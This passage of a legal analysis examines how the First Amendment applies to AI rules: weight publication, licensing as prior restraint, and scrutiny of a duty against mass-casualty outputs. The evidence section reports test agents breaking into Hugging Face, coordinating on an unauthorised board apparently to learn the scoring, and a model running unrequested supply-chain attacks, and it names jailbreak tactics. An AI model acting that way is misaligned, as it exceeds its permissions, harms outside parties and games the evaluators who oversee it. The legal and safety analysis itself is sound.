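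Such a developer could also rely on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Pharmacies had been selling records of which doctors prescribed which drugs, and drug companies used them to tailor their sales pitches. Vermont barred the sale and use of the records for marketing unless the doctor agreed, and argued that it was only regulating access to a commodity. The Supreme Court struck the law down and said there was a strong argument that the records were speech. It compared the law to one forbidding trade magazines to buy ink. The developer would argue that the numbers in a model can be speech if entries in a pharmacy database can.

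The analogy between pharmacy records and model weights has some force, because the drug companies used the records as raw material for speech, much as people use weights. But a person can read a pharmacy record and learn that a certain doctor prescribes a certain drug, and people cannot read weights that way. The Court also did not have to decide whether the records were speech, because Vermont had burdened particular speakers and a particular kind of message by letting researchers use records that marketers could not. A limit on publishing weights would be legally safer if it applied to every publisher. If universities could release a dangerous model but companies could not, the law would look more like Vermont's.

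A court would most likely treat limits on publishing weights much as the court in *Corley* treated DeCSS. Salib and colleagues themselves regard general AI models as tools that people use partly for expression, and limits on such tools usually receive intermediate scrutiny. A court that found no expression in weights might apply rational basis review, but a legislature would be unwise to count on it.

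### The conduct label after Chiles v. Salazar

Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado, challenged a state law against conversion therapy for minors, meaning attempts to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. She only talked with her clients, but Colorado called this a treatment. The lower courts agreed that the law regulated professional conduct, applied rational basis review and refused to suspend its enforcement against her.

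In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one on 31 March and sent the case back for more demanding review. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that Colorado could not turn Chiles's speech into conduct by calling it conduct or treatment. He added that the state's law might mostly regulate conduct when applied to other people, but as applied to her it regulated only speech, and it allowed one view of a client's sexuality while forbidding another. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, arguing that the law restricted speech only as part of regulating medical care.

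The majority described two ways a law can restrict speech incidentally. The law may restrict speech, such as an offer to sell contraband, that is closely tied to separately unlawful conduct, or it may restrict expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to the message, as when a ban on outdoor fires prevents someone from burning a flag. The Court took the flag example from *Sorrell*, so a state defending an AI law can cite that decision too.

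*Chiles* does little to weaken duty 1 or the security provision, because neither controls what anyone may say. It may even strengthen the provision on AI agents, which regulates entry into computers, whatever message an agent sends. An agent would break into a hospital's network by sending text commands, but those commands are part of the break-in, which is already illegal when a person does it. A developer would struggle to argue that a case like this is about speech.

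The agent provision would be more vulnerable to a free speech challenge if the legislature extended it to public websites. People use agents to gather information and might use them to post comments. A ban on either activity would burden those people's speech even if no computer owner had been harmed. The state would then have to defend the ban under intermediate scrutiny, or strict scrutiny if it covered only certain subjects.

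Limits on publishing weights are harder to fit into the majority's account. Publishing a file is not separately unlawful, so if a court finds that weights are expressive, the state has to show that its reasons have nothing to do with what the weights express. This is fairly easy to show if the concern is that a model will attack power stations by itself, but harder if the concern is that people will follow the model's instructions, because the harm then depends on what those instructions communicate.

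But unlike Colorado's law, a ban on helping people make nerve agents does not take sides in a debate. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately that a law based on content but neutral between viewpoints would have presented a harder question. She noted that the Court has sometimes relaxed its scrutiny when there was no real concern that officials were suppressing ideas. That reasoning could help a state defend a narrow limit on dangerous models, though only two justices endorsed it.

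### When a rule on inputs is a rule on outputs

Opponents of these laws can argue that a state unable to ban an answer could instead ban whatever a developer needs to produce it. The argument is strongest against controls on training data. If a law forbade developers to train on virology papers, an official would have to check the subject of each paper. The law would therefore be content based on its face, even though it regulated the model's training data rather than its answers, and a court would probably apply strict scrutiny.

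The argument also has some force against limits on publishing weights, depending on how the state decides which models are dangerous. SB 1047 covered models trained with very large amounts of computing power and models with equivalent capabilities. An official can check computing power from records, but someone has to test the model to check its capabilities. Salib and colleagues imagine regulations under which experts try to make a model design a new bioweapon. If the experts succeed and the developer cannot prevent such requests, the developer has to keep the model off the market. The professors think this would be constitutional, even if it kept frontier models from being released.

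A critic could reply that this is duty 3 applied at an earlier stage, because the examiners ask the model dangerous questions and use its answers to decide whether the public may have it. Salib and colleagues can accept this description because they do not think the answers are generally protected human expression. A judge who followed *Lamont*, and so thought that listeners have a strong right to those answers, would be less willing to call the release limit a rule about conduct. The defence of the limit therefore depends partly on the unresolved dispute about outputs.

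A neutrally worded rule can also be enforced selectively. For example, officials might ignore late registrations from most developers but prosecute the one whose chatbot had criticised the governor. In *Arcara* the Supreme Court said that the bookshop might have had a claim of selective prosecution if it had shown that officials wanted to suppress its books. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's separate opinion similarly distinguished the case from one in which a city used a nuisance law as a pretext for closing a shop that sold indecent books.

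Salib and colleagues think a state would fail even a lenient test if it rejected every developer's safety certification without reading it, or deliberately set standards that nobody could meet. Duty 1 gives officials few chances to do either, because a developer that has filed the form may train its model and publish what it likes.

### From safest to most exposed

The four provisions differ mainly in how much they interfere with people who want to communicate:

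1. **The ban on entering computers without permission is the safest.** It forbids an agent to do what the law already forbids people to do, so it does not single out AI developers. It should need only rational basis review if it does not extend to public websites.
2. **The duty to protect weights from theft comes next.** It applies specifically to AI developers, which allows them to make the argument from *Minneapolis Star*, but it does not stop them from publishing anything or make them say anything.
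3. **Registration of training runs is slightly more exposed.** It is open to the same argument and also requires the company to make a statement to the state. It should still pass easily if the form asks only for basic facts about the run.
4. **The limit on publishing weights is the most exposed.** It keeps a model from people who want to study it or write with it, and the state will probably face intermediate scrutiny. If the state bases the limit on the written answers a model gives, a court might apply strict scrutiny instead.

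## Licensing and testing before release as prior restraint

Duty 2 of the example statute requires the developer to test each model, and the developer may not release even a harmless model until a state office approves it. This goes further than a limit on publishing dangerous weights. If a court decides that releasing a model is speech, or is closely connected with speech, duty 2 is a prior restraint. The state might then lose even if it could lawfully have penalised the same release afterwards.

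### Why courts distrust permission in advance

In the 1920s a judge shut down a Minneapolis newspaper that had accused local officials of protecting gangsters. He acted under a Minnesota law that treated "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" papers as a nuisance. The Supreme Court reversed his order in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) and said that the chief purpose of the constitutional guarantee was to prevent such restraints. The officials could still sue for libel. The Court allowed rare exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from printing troopship sailing dates in wartime.

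The public can judge whether a punishment imposed after publication was fair, because it has seen what was published, but hardly anyone can tell whether an official had a good reason to refuse permission beforehand. People who depend on the official's permission also have a reason not to annoy him. For example, a developer with a model awaiting approval might hesitate to criticise the governor who appoints the head of the licensing office.

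In 1971 the government asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified Defense Department study of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused, and the justices gave their reasons in separate opinions. Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Justice Byron White, wanted proof that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people." Justice William Brennan wanted proof of something comparable to endangering a ship already at sea. Later courts have used Stewart's test, though only two justices signed his opinion.

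Duty 2 could almost never meet that standard, because when the developer applies, nobody knows yet whether the model is dangerous. The state requires the safety tests to find out. It would therefore have to argue that duty 2 is a licensing scheme, which courts sometimes allow if it has the right safeguards.

### What a licensing scheme needs

Maryland once required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without submitting it. The state conceded that the board would have licensed the film, but convicted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It allowed states to keep licensing films, but only with three safeguards.

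First, the censor must act within a brief period fixed in advance, because a board with no deadline can suppress a film by never answering. Any restraint before a judge rules may only preserve the existing situation, and only for the shortest time that sound court procedure allows.

The second is prompt review by a court. Chicago tried to provide this with a rule that gave film cases priority and set a hearing within five days of the exhibitor's answer. In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the rule was not enough because nothing guaranteed a prompt decision after the hearing.

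The third is that the censor must start the lawsuit and prove that the Constitution does not protect the film, usually because it is obscene. The justices later disagreed about how widely this requirement applies. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), a case about licences for sexually oriented businesses, three of them thought the city did not have to start the lawsuit, because a business that needed a licence to operate would sue on its own. Three others would have kept the requirement. A large AI developer would almost certainly sue, so a court might excuse the state from having to start the lawsuit.

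Film licensing remained possible under these safeguards. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland*, all but one of the states still censoring films gave up within two years. Maryland rewrote its statute to comply and went on censoring until 1981.

A licensing scheme also fails if it gives officials too much discretion. Lakewood, Ohio, required newspapers to get a permit from the mayor before putting coin-operated racks on public property, and let him refuse any permit he thought was not in the public interest. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court held that this standard did not meaningfully limit the mayor's discretion. The Court would not assume that he would act in good faith, because the rule against unbounded discretion exists to make that assumption unnecessary. It also let the newspaper challenge the ordinance without first applying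 for a permit. A developer could use the same argument to challenge duty 2 as soon as it took effect.

The Court distinguished ordinary building permits. A hostile official could use one to delay a newspaper's new printing plant, but he would rarely get the chance, and most applicants would not be publishers. The state would compare duty 2 to a building permit because it covers models that design proteins as well as models that write essays. The developer would compare it to the newspaper rack permits because the developer would need permission for every new model, and most of its models would produce text for the public.

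Courts review permit requirements less strictly when they don't depend on what people say. The Chicago Park District required a permit for any event of more than fifty people, and organisers of rallies for legalising marijuana challenged the rule. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a content-neutral permit scheme did not need the *Freedman* safeguards, though it still needed adequate standards to guide officials and effective review in court.

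Duty 2 is hard to fit under *Thomas*, as the state would like, because examiners testing for biological capability look at the content of the model's answers about biology. A park official can check the size of a rally without asking what it is about.

### Bernstein and the encryption licences

The encryption case of the 1990s shows how these rules apply to software. Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. Its source code, the text that programmers write and read, filled fewer than four printed pages. He meant it partly as a political point about the export rules, which controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, a common mathematical tool. Snuffle showed how to build an encryption system around such a function.

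Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could publish his work. Officials replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence for the code, a set of instructions in English and his academic paper. They dropped the claim about the paper only after he sued in 1995.

The rules defined "export" broadly enough to include posting code online where foreigners could download it. They covered source code on a disk but not the same code printed in a book. Officials decided case by case whether an export was consistent with national security and foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants could appeal a denial within the agency but not in court.

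Marilyn Patel, a federal district judge, held that source code was speech and then ruled the State Department's licensing rules unconstitutional. The government moved the licensing to the Commerce Department, and in 1997 she struck down the new rules too. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with her by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999).

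Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. The government argued that it was regulating only what the code could do, but she replied that speech does not lose its protection just because it also has a function. She noted that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not let officials license what people say aloud.

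The licensing rules then failed easily. The standard of "national security and foreign policy" gave officials no more guidance than "the public interest" had given Lakewood's mayor. A referral to the President made the 90-day limit meaningless, and the rules barred courts from reviewing licensing decisions. Fletcher did not need to decide whether the government also had to go to court first. She also cited evidence that software companies avoided criticising the export controls in public because they depended on the officials who ran the controls.

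Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He thought exporting encryption code was closer to conduct than speech, because most people who obtain the code want it to keep their messages secret and have no interest in reading it. He would have allowed Bernstein to challenge the rules only as they applied to his own academic work.

The panel's opinion lasted less than five months. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* recounts that the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the opinion. The government then loosened its rules on open-source encryption, and the court sent the case back without rehearing it. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but Patel dismissed his case in 2003. Information Security News reported that she relied on assurances from the Justice Department and told him he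 could return if he faced a serious threat of enforcement. His lawyers complained that the government had kept changing the rules to derail the case. A state that expected to lose over duty 2 could also loosen its rules before a court decided the case, which would give developers looser rules but no precedent.

Even if the opinion were still in force, it would not settle whether model weights are speech. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code and read the case as denying object code protection. But the judges expressed no opinion on object code, explaining in a footnote that Snuffle did not involve any and that nobody had offered evidence that cryptographers used it to express ideas. Their ruling about source code relied on many expert statements about how people in the field communicate. A developer would need similar evidence about weights, which would be harder to find.

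The developer might still rely on *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which has not been withdrawn. In that case the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment protects source code. But the court also said that judges should consider what code does when they weigh the government's interest in regulating it, which would help the state if the model could plan a cyber-attack.

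If a court found that releasing a model was expressive, *Bernstein*'s analysis of licensing would matter more than its analysis of code. Officials could easily administer duty 2 with the same vague standard and open-ended delays as the licensing scheme in that case.

### The hydrogen-bomb article

Encryption mostly helps people keep secrets. The nearest precedent for knowledge that might help someone kill on a huge scale is the government's 1979 suit against the magazine *The Progressive*. The magazine planned to publish an article by Howard Morland, based on unclassified sources, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

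Judge Robert Warren temporarily stopped publication on 9 March and issued a preliminary injunction later that month. According to EBSCO's summary of the evidence, experts agreed that the article was accurate but disagreed about whether it was dangerous. Government witnesses thought it could help others build a fusion bomb, while defence witnesses said scientists already knew what was in it. One statement, reproduced in Opinion Archives' *The United States vs. The Progressive*, said the basic "secret" took up eleven lines of the manuscript and suggested that many competent scientists could deduce it from public documents.

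Warren reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its First Amendment rights, but wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all" (quoted in Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"*). He concluded that the government had met Stewart's standard from the Pentagon Papers case.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the standard's wording. A country that read the article would still have needed years of work and a lot of industrial equipment to build a bomb, so the damage was neither certain nor immediate. Warren seems to have accepted a lower probability because the possible harm was so large. A state defending duty 2 would want a judge to reason the same way about an engineered virus.

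No higher court decided whether he was right. While the case was on appeal, a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped its case. The magazine ran the article in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. The injunction had kept the article out of print for less than eight months.

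The ruling does not bind other courts, and it differs from duty 2 in a way that favours developers. Warren restrained one article after hearing experts who had read it argue about it, whereas duty 2 would hold back every covered model before anyone had found anything wrong with it. But the tests in duty 2 could give a later judge better evidence than Warren had, because examiners can watch what a model does, while the witnesses in 1979 could only predict what a reader might do.

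### Licensing models and classifying research

Mark and Scher expect courts to be more lenient towards licensing AI models than towards classifying AI research. They base their licensing scheme on three existing ones. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and, separately, its manufacture. The Food and Drug Administration follows a drug from laboratory studies through human trials and monitors it once it is on sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a permit to build a reactor, a licence to operate it, and features that prevent accidents. For AI, officials could control when a developer trains a model, publishes its weights or offers it over the internet. The developer would have to present a case that the model was safe.

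They call this an administrative prior restraint and think courts would uphold it if it had clear standards, prompt decisions, judicial review and a burden on the government to justify any refusal. They argue that the tests would be designed to detect dangerous conduct, such as seeking power or deceiving users, and not to suppress opinions. They contrast this with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which avoids questions about the Tiananmen Square protests. They also cite decisions upholding controls on software, including a requirement that sellers of automated trading advice register with a federal regulator.

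The comparison with aircraft, drugs and reactors shows that agencies can run complicated approval schemes, but it is much less useful for the First Amendment question. Aircraft do not produce text, and courts have had no reason to ask whether certifying them restrains speech. Safety training can also change answers that are unrelated to danger. Mark and Scher acknowledge that it can worsen a model's political biases, and that a court might well find text-based tests content based.

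Drug-style licensing also conflicts with *Freedman* over who bears the burden of proof. A drug company must show that its drug is safe, and Mark and Scher would likewise make the developer present the case for its model, whereas *Freedman* puts the burden on the censor. A legislature could reconcile the two by requiring the developer to hand over its evidence and the state to justify any refusal. This would be weaker than drug licensing, because the model would go on sale if the evidence was inconclusive.

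If the government treated certain discoveries about training AI as "born secret", or classified from the moment they are made, researchers could not publish them or discuss them at conferences. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment clearly protects academic research and probably protects commercial research, though perhaps less strongly. Asking a court to stop a paper's publication would create a prior restraint, though marking the paper secret would not do so by itself. The government would then have to meet the standard from the Pentagon Papers case. In 1979 it could point to the destruction hydrogen bombs had caused in tests, but Mark and Scher, writing in 2025, saw no comparable demonstration for AI.

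Secrecy would also be harder to maintain than it was for nuclear weapons. Someone who learns a better training method may need only computers to use it, whereas building a bomb also requires scarce materials. And the government often avoids prosecuting leaks because a public trial can reveal more secrets.

### Duty 2 in two versions

Suppose a developer applies for approval on 1 March. Under the first version of duty 2, it may not release the model until the office "is satisfied that the model is reasonably safe." The statute sets no deadline and does not mention the courts.

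If releasing a model is speech, this version fails every part of the analysis. "Reasonably safe" leaves the decision to the official's judgement, as "the public interest" did in *Lakewood*. The office could ask for more tests every month without ever formally refusing, so the developer would have no refusal to appeal and the office would never have to prove anything. This version would fail even if it were treated as content-neutral, because *Thomas* still requires standards that limit the official's discretion.

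In the second version, the office publishes a fixed set of 200 tasks and a pass mark, which a model meets if it completes fewer than 20 of them. The office has 30 days to decide, and the model is approved if it misses that deadline. If the office refuses approval, it must sue within five days and prove in court that the model failed, and the court must rule within another 30 days. The office would have to decide by 31 March and sue by 5 April, and the developer would have a ruling by 5 May.

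This version satisfies *Lakewood* and the procedural parts of *Freedman*, and it satisfies *Thomas* if a court accepts that the tests are content neutral. But procedure may not be enough, because the judge reviewing duty 2 would decide only whether the model had completed 20 tasks, which does not show that its answers are unprotected. In a film case, the judge had to decide whether the film was obscene and therefore unprotected. If the model's answers are protected speech and the tests are content based, the state would still have to justify the pass mark under strict scrutiny.

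Fixed criteria also go out of date quickly. Mark and Scher note that a federal agency can need up to 208 days to get approval to send companies a new set of questions, and they want Congress to exempt AI regulators from such delays. But if the office could rewrite its tests at any time, it could do so after seeing a model it wanted to stop. A developer would then have a good argument that the office's discretion was unbounded.

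### Testing without approval

Duty 2 combines a testing requirement with a licensing requirement, and a legislature could separate them. It could require a developer to test its model before release and file the results, but let the developer decide whether to release it. SB 1047, under which developers would have certified their own compliance, was closer to this than to a licence.

A rule requiring developers to test a model and file the results before release would probably not be a prior restraint. It might delay release while the tests ran, but no official could prolong the delay or refuse permission because he disliked the model. Running the tests looks like conduct rather than speech, as does registering a training run. The filing requirement could still raise a compelled-speech objection, especially if the developer had to give its opinion of the risks as well as the test scores.

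The drawback is that a developer could release a model that had failed its tests. The state could try to deter this with penalties or damages, or ask a judge to block that model's release. If the judge considered the release speech, her order would be a prior restraint, and the state would have to meet the standard that Warren applied to *The Progressive*. The state would at least have test results for that model, and the order could still keep the weights from spreading if nobody had copied them yet.

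## Whether rules against catastrophic harm could pass strict or intermediate scrutiny

Suppose a developer challenges duty 3 of the example statute, which requires developers to prevent outputs that materially help mass-casualty attacks, and the judge applies strict or intermediate scrutiny. Under either test, she will consider why the state wants the rule, what evidence it has of the danger, and how much harmless speech the rule restricts. Preventing such attacks is an excellent reason for the rule, but the state's evidence of the danger is uneven. The state will probably have the most trouble explaining why the rule covers answers that could not help anyone kill many people.

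### How often laws survive

Lawyers have said since the 1970s that strict scrutiny is strict in theory but fatal in fact, meaning that hardly any law survives it. Winkler (2006), in *Fatal in Theory and Strict in Fact*, checked this claim against the published federal decisions from 1990 to 2003 that applied strict scrutiny in a final ruling. Courts upheld the law in 137 of 459 applications, or 30%. The survival rate was highest in religious-liberty cases, at 59%, and lowest in free-speech cases, at 22% of 222 applications.

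Across all kinds of rights, courts upheld 49% of the acts of Congress they reviewed, compared with 23% of state legislation and constitutional provisions. Winkler found that federal laws did better in speech cases too, so duty 3 might be more likely to survive if Congress enacted it rather than a state.

These figures are only a rough guide. Winkler suspected that judges publish more opinions when they strike laws down, in which case the true survival rate was higher. But the rate also fell during the study, from just over 40% in the first three years to 20% in the last three. Many of the speech cases concerned election campaigns, signs or indecency, and preventing a chemical attack would be a stronger reason for a law than the government had in most of them.

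The Supreme Court has since made strict scrutiny sound harder to pass. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) upheld a Texas law that requires websites publishing sexually explicit material to check that their visitors are adults. It refused to apply strict scrutiny, partly because doing so would have cast doubt on long-accepted age checks in shops. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Big Free Speech Takeaway from Today's Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) quotes the majority's description of strict scrutiny as "fatal in fact absent truly extraordinary circumstances."

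According to an analysis from AEI, a think tank, Justice Clarence Thomas, who wrote the opinion, noted that a statute had survived strict scrutiny in only one speech case where at least five justices thought the test applied. That case, *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, concerned support for terrorist groups and is probably the most useful precedent for a government defending duty 3 under strict scrutiny.

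*Paxton* may also help governments qualify for intermediate scrutiny. Minors have no First Amendment right to material that is obscene for them, so the majority treated Texas's law as a rule about unprotected activity that burdened adults only incidentally. A state could similarly argue that nobody has a right to instructions for mass killing, and that any burden on chemists with legitimate purposes is incidental.

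This argument would face resistance. Justice Elena Kagan's dissent in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* called for strict scrutiny because Texas' age-verification law made it harder for adults to see protected speech and did so based on the speech's content (quoted in Howe, 2025, *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites*). In an article also called *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), a lawyer for the losing side argues that the ruling covers only material harmful to minors. It is also harder for a chatbot to check whether someone asking about nerve agents is a student or a poisoner than for a website to check a visitor's age.

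Governments win more often under intermediate scrutiny, though they still lose many cases. Valeska (2026), in *Intermediate Scrutiny as Proportionality Review in First Amendment Doctrine*, counted 434 federal appellate decisions from 2006 to 2025. Challengers won at least some relief in 40% of them, and in 35% of those about content-neutral laws. An earlier study of 1983 to 2005 put the figure for content-neutral laws at about 19%. Challengers won only 24% of cases about the side effects of sexually oriented businesses, where courts follow *City of Renton*. A state would therefore benefit if judges accepted Salib's comparison between duty 3 and Renton's rules on adult cinemas.

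### The interest in preventing mass death

Preventing mass death would count as a compelling interest, and so also as an important one. In *Holder*, the Supreme Court called fighting terrorism "an urgent objective of the highest order." Salib and colleagues point out that under intermediate scrutiny, the Court has accepted interests as modest as preserving access to broadcast television and preventing petty crime.

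The scale of the harm may help the state even under the harshest form of strict scrutiny. *Strict Judicial Scrutiny* (Fallon 2007) found that courts apply at least three versions of the test. In one, judges weigh the government's reasons against the right, and in another they look mainly for an improper motive. In the harshest, a law that infringes a basic right almost always fails unless it is needed to avert a catastrophe or something close to one. The exception for "truly extraordinary circumstances" in *Paxton* seems similar. A law against helping people make nerve agents has a better claim to that exception than almost any other restriction on speech.

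But the state must connect this interest to each kind of answer it forbids. It cannot justify a ban on instructions for making rat poison just by citing how many people a nerve agent could kill. It must also show that the danger is real, because a harm can be enormous and still be very unlikely.

### How much proof courts want

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, California cited psychological research to defend its ban on selling violent video games to minors. Some studies had found correlations between the games and small effects, such as children making louder noises shortly after playing. One of the researchers had found similar effects from cartoons. The state conceded that it could not show a direct causal link to harm, but argued that the legislature could make a reasonable prediction based on disputed studies.

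The Supreme Court replied that California was relying on a case that applied intermediate scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny, the Court said, the state bore the risk of uncertainty, so "ambiguous proof" was not enough. A developer challenging duty 3 would probably cite this passage whenever experts disagreed about what a model could help someone do.

The government had no better proof of harm in *Holder*. The plaintiffs wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, a designated terrorist organisation, how to use international law to resolve disputes peacefully. Nobody showed that these lessons would lead to an attack. The Court still accepted the view of Congress and the State Department that peaceful help could free a group's resources for violence and make the group look more legitimate. It reasoned that officials trying to prevent attacks often have to act on incomplete information,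 and that judges have less expertise in national security than those officials do.

The Court deferred again in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had required the video app TikTok either to separate from its Chinese owner, ByteDance, or to stop operating in the United States, where it had 170 million users. The government feared that China would obtain Americans' data through the company. The Court acknowledged having no evidence that China had done so yet, but it upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny because Congress could reasonably predict the danger.

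Valeska criticises the Court for applying this deference to the remedy as well as the risk. TikTok had proposed storing Americans' data in the United States, with outside audits and government oversight, and the Court barely explained why that would not work. After the ruling, the government put off enforcing the law for more than a year, which made its claim of urgency less convincing. A state could weaken its own case in the same way if it warned of a catastrophe and then did not enforce duty 3.

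*Holder* and *TikTok* would help Congress more than they would help a state, because both concerned federal laws about foreign threats, on which the national government has special responsibilities and secret information. *Holder* was also limited to help that people gave in coordination with designated terrorist groups, while Duty 3 would restrict answers to anyone who asked. The Court said in *Holder* that it was not deciding whether Congress could restrict independent speech.

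Courts can strike down ordinary safety laws even under intermediate scrutiny. Oklahoma City barred pedestrians from standing on many of its road medians, where people had held signs and asked for donations. The city said this was dangerous. In *McCraw v. City of Oklahoma City* (2020), a federal appeals court ruled against the city, noting that it had not given an example of a pedestrian being hurt on those medians. The court also asked why the city could not restrict only the most dangerous places or the busiest hours.

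A state trying to prevent the first AI-assisted pandemic cannot cite earlier ones as evidence. It would have to persuade the judge that the problem to be solved is the models' present ability to help attackers. Tests of the models, and experiments with people using them, would then matter more than the record of past attacks.

### The record a government could file in October 2026

The strongest evidence concerns cyber-attacks. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought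 the agents attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) describes simulations in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or suppliers they rely on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside the task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol completed such an attack in 6.3% of runs. Because these were simulations without the usual safeguards, the percentages do not show how often the public version would attack a real network.

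The state could also use developers' own findings as evidence of danger. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber-attack capability under its risk framework. A company that made such a finding and later sued would struggle to argue that the danger isn't real. But a company's threshold is not a legal standard, and a court could accept the finding and still doubt that the state's remedy was necessary.

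None of this evidence shows that a model could kill large numbers of people, which is the harm that duty 3 addresses. A state would need experts to explain how a similar attack could disable a hospital network or a chemical plant's safety controls, preferably with results from tests in realistic copies of those systems.

The evidence on biological and chemical weapons is weaker. Salib cites a 2023 experiment in which publicly available chatbots took an hour to identify four potential pandemic pathogens and name companies that might supply the necessary DNA without checking the order. The chatbots provided worrying information, but nobody in the experiment tried to make a virus.

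Anthropic (2026), in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both sides in a lawsuit could quote this document. The state would emphasise that the model could help attackers, while a developer would point out that well-resourced attackers already have money and expertise, and that the public does not get the model without its safeguards.

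A developer's best evidence would be *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of whether AI models helped 153 novices with biology laboratory work. It found no statistically significant effect on the main outcome. Random assignment makes the trial much better evidence about cause and effect than the correlations in *Brown*. A developer would argue that the state wants to suppress answers that did not reliably help novices in the most careful test available.

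The state could reply that the trial tested models from mid-2025, which more capable ones have since replaced. The participants were also novices, so the trial does not show how much a model might help a trained biologist. A trial of this size can also miss a moderate effect, so its result does not prove that the models made no difference. However, no comparable trial of the 2026 models appears to have been published.

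These replies might be enough under intermediate scrutiny, because a legislature may make reasonable predictions from disputed evidence. Under strict scrutiny they would leave the judge uncertain, and under *Brown* the state bears the risk of uncertainty. New trials with current models could therefore greatly affect the outcome, in either direction.

The state's evidence is strongest in the cases least likely to trigger First Amendment scrutiny. A court will probably treat an AI agent's break-in as conduct rather than speech. The developer has a much better speech claim when a chatbot explains how to grow a virus, and the state has less evidence that the explanation would let someone carry out an attack.

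### The margin of safety

Even with good evidence, the state would have to decide how far duty 3 should reach. A rule limited to the most dangerous answers, such as a method for making the nerve agent VX, is the most likely to survive strict scrutiny, but Salib doubts it would prevent a catastrophe.

Users can get around a model's safety training, for example by claiming to be writing a story or asking the model to play a criminal. Even if a model refuses every test request for instructions to make the nerve agent VX, it might still give them after release, when millions of people can try new prompts.

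Suppose one attempt in 100,000 gets past a model's safeguards. Examiners who make 10,000 attempts have only about a one-in-ten chance of seeing a failure. If the public then makes a million attempts, about ten should succeed. The examiners could test carefully, find nothing and approve a model that will give out the method.

Salib's solution is to attach legal consequences to less dangerous answers as well. A model that explains how to make tear gas or rat poison may have safeguards weak enough for someone to get the method for VX. Examiners are more likely to see these lesser failures because they should happen more often. The law would therefore include a safety margin by forbidding some answers that are not themselves catastrophic.

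A rule against catastrophic harm is harder to defend if it also blocks answers about tear gas and rat poison, which cannot cause mass death. A farmer might ask what is in rat poison, and a protester might ask what the police have just used on her. If these answers are protected speech, the rule would restrict some harmless speech to reduce the chance of dangerous speech.

Salib thinks such a rule might fail strict scrutiny because of *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004). Congress had made it a crime to post material harmful to minors on the internet for commercial purposes. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Strict Scrutiny* explains that the Supreme Court accepted that protecting minors was a compelling interest but ruled against the law because filtering software would restrict less speech. Parents could install a filter at home without limiting what adults elsewhere could read.

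*Ashcroft* concerned a different method of protecting children, so it does not directly settle whether a law may include a margin of safety. A separate case, *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), is closer. The government defended a ban on computer-generated child pornography partly by arguing that such images made it harder to prosecute people who used real children. The Court held that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a means of suppressing unlawful speech. A developer would argue that a ban on answers about tear gas also suppresses lawful speech for that purpose.

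The state could reply that the computer-generated images were not evidence that anyone had abused a child, whereas a model's explanation of tear gas may be evidence that the model is unsafe. That is a good argument if models that explain tear gas are also easier to trick into explaining VX, but the state would need data showing that they are. Without that data, it would be asking the judge to accept the most restrictive part of the law on intuition.

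Changes in safeguards have made that connection harder to assume. In June 2024, Salib and colleagues wrote that there was no reliable way to prevent users from getting round a model's safeguards. By 2026, developers were combining refusal training with separate programs that screened for dangerous material, and they kept some capabilities from most users. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber capabilities.

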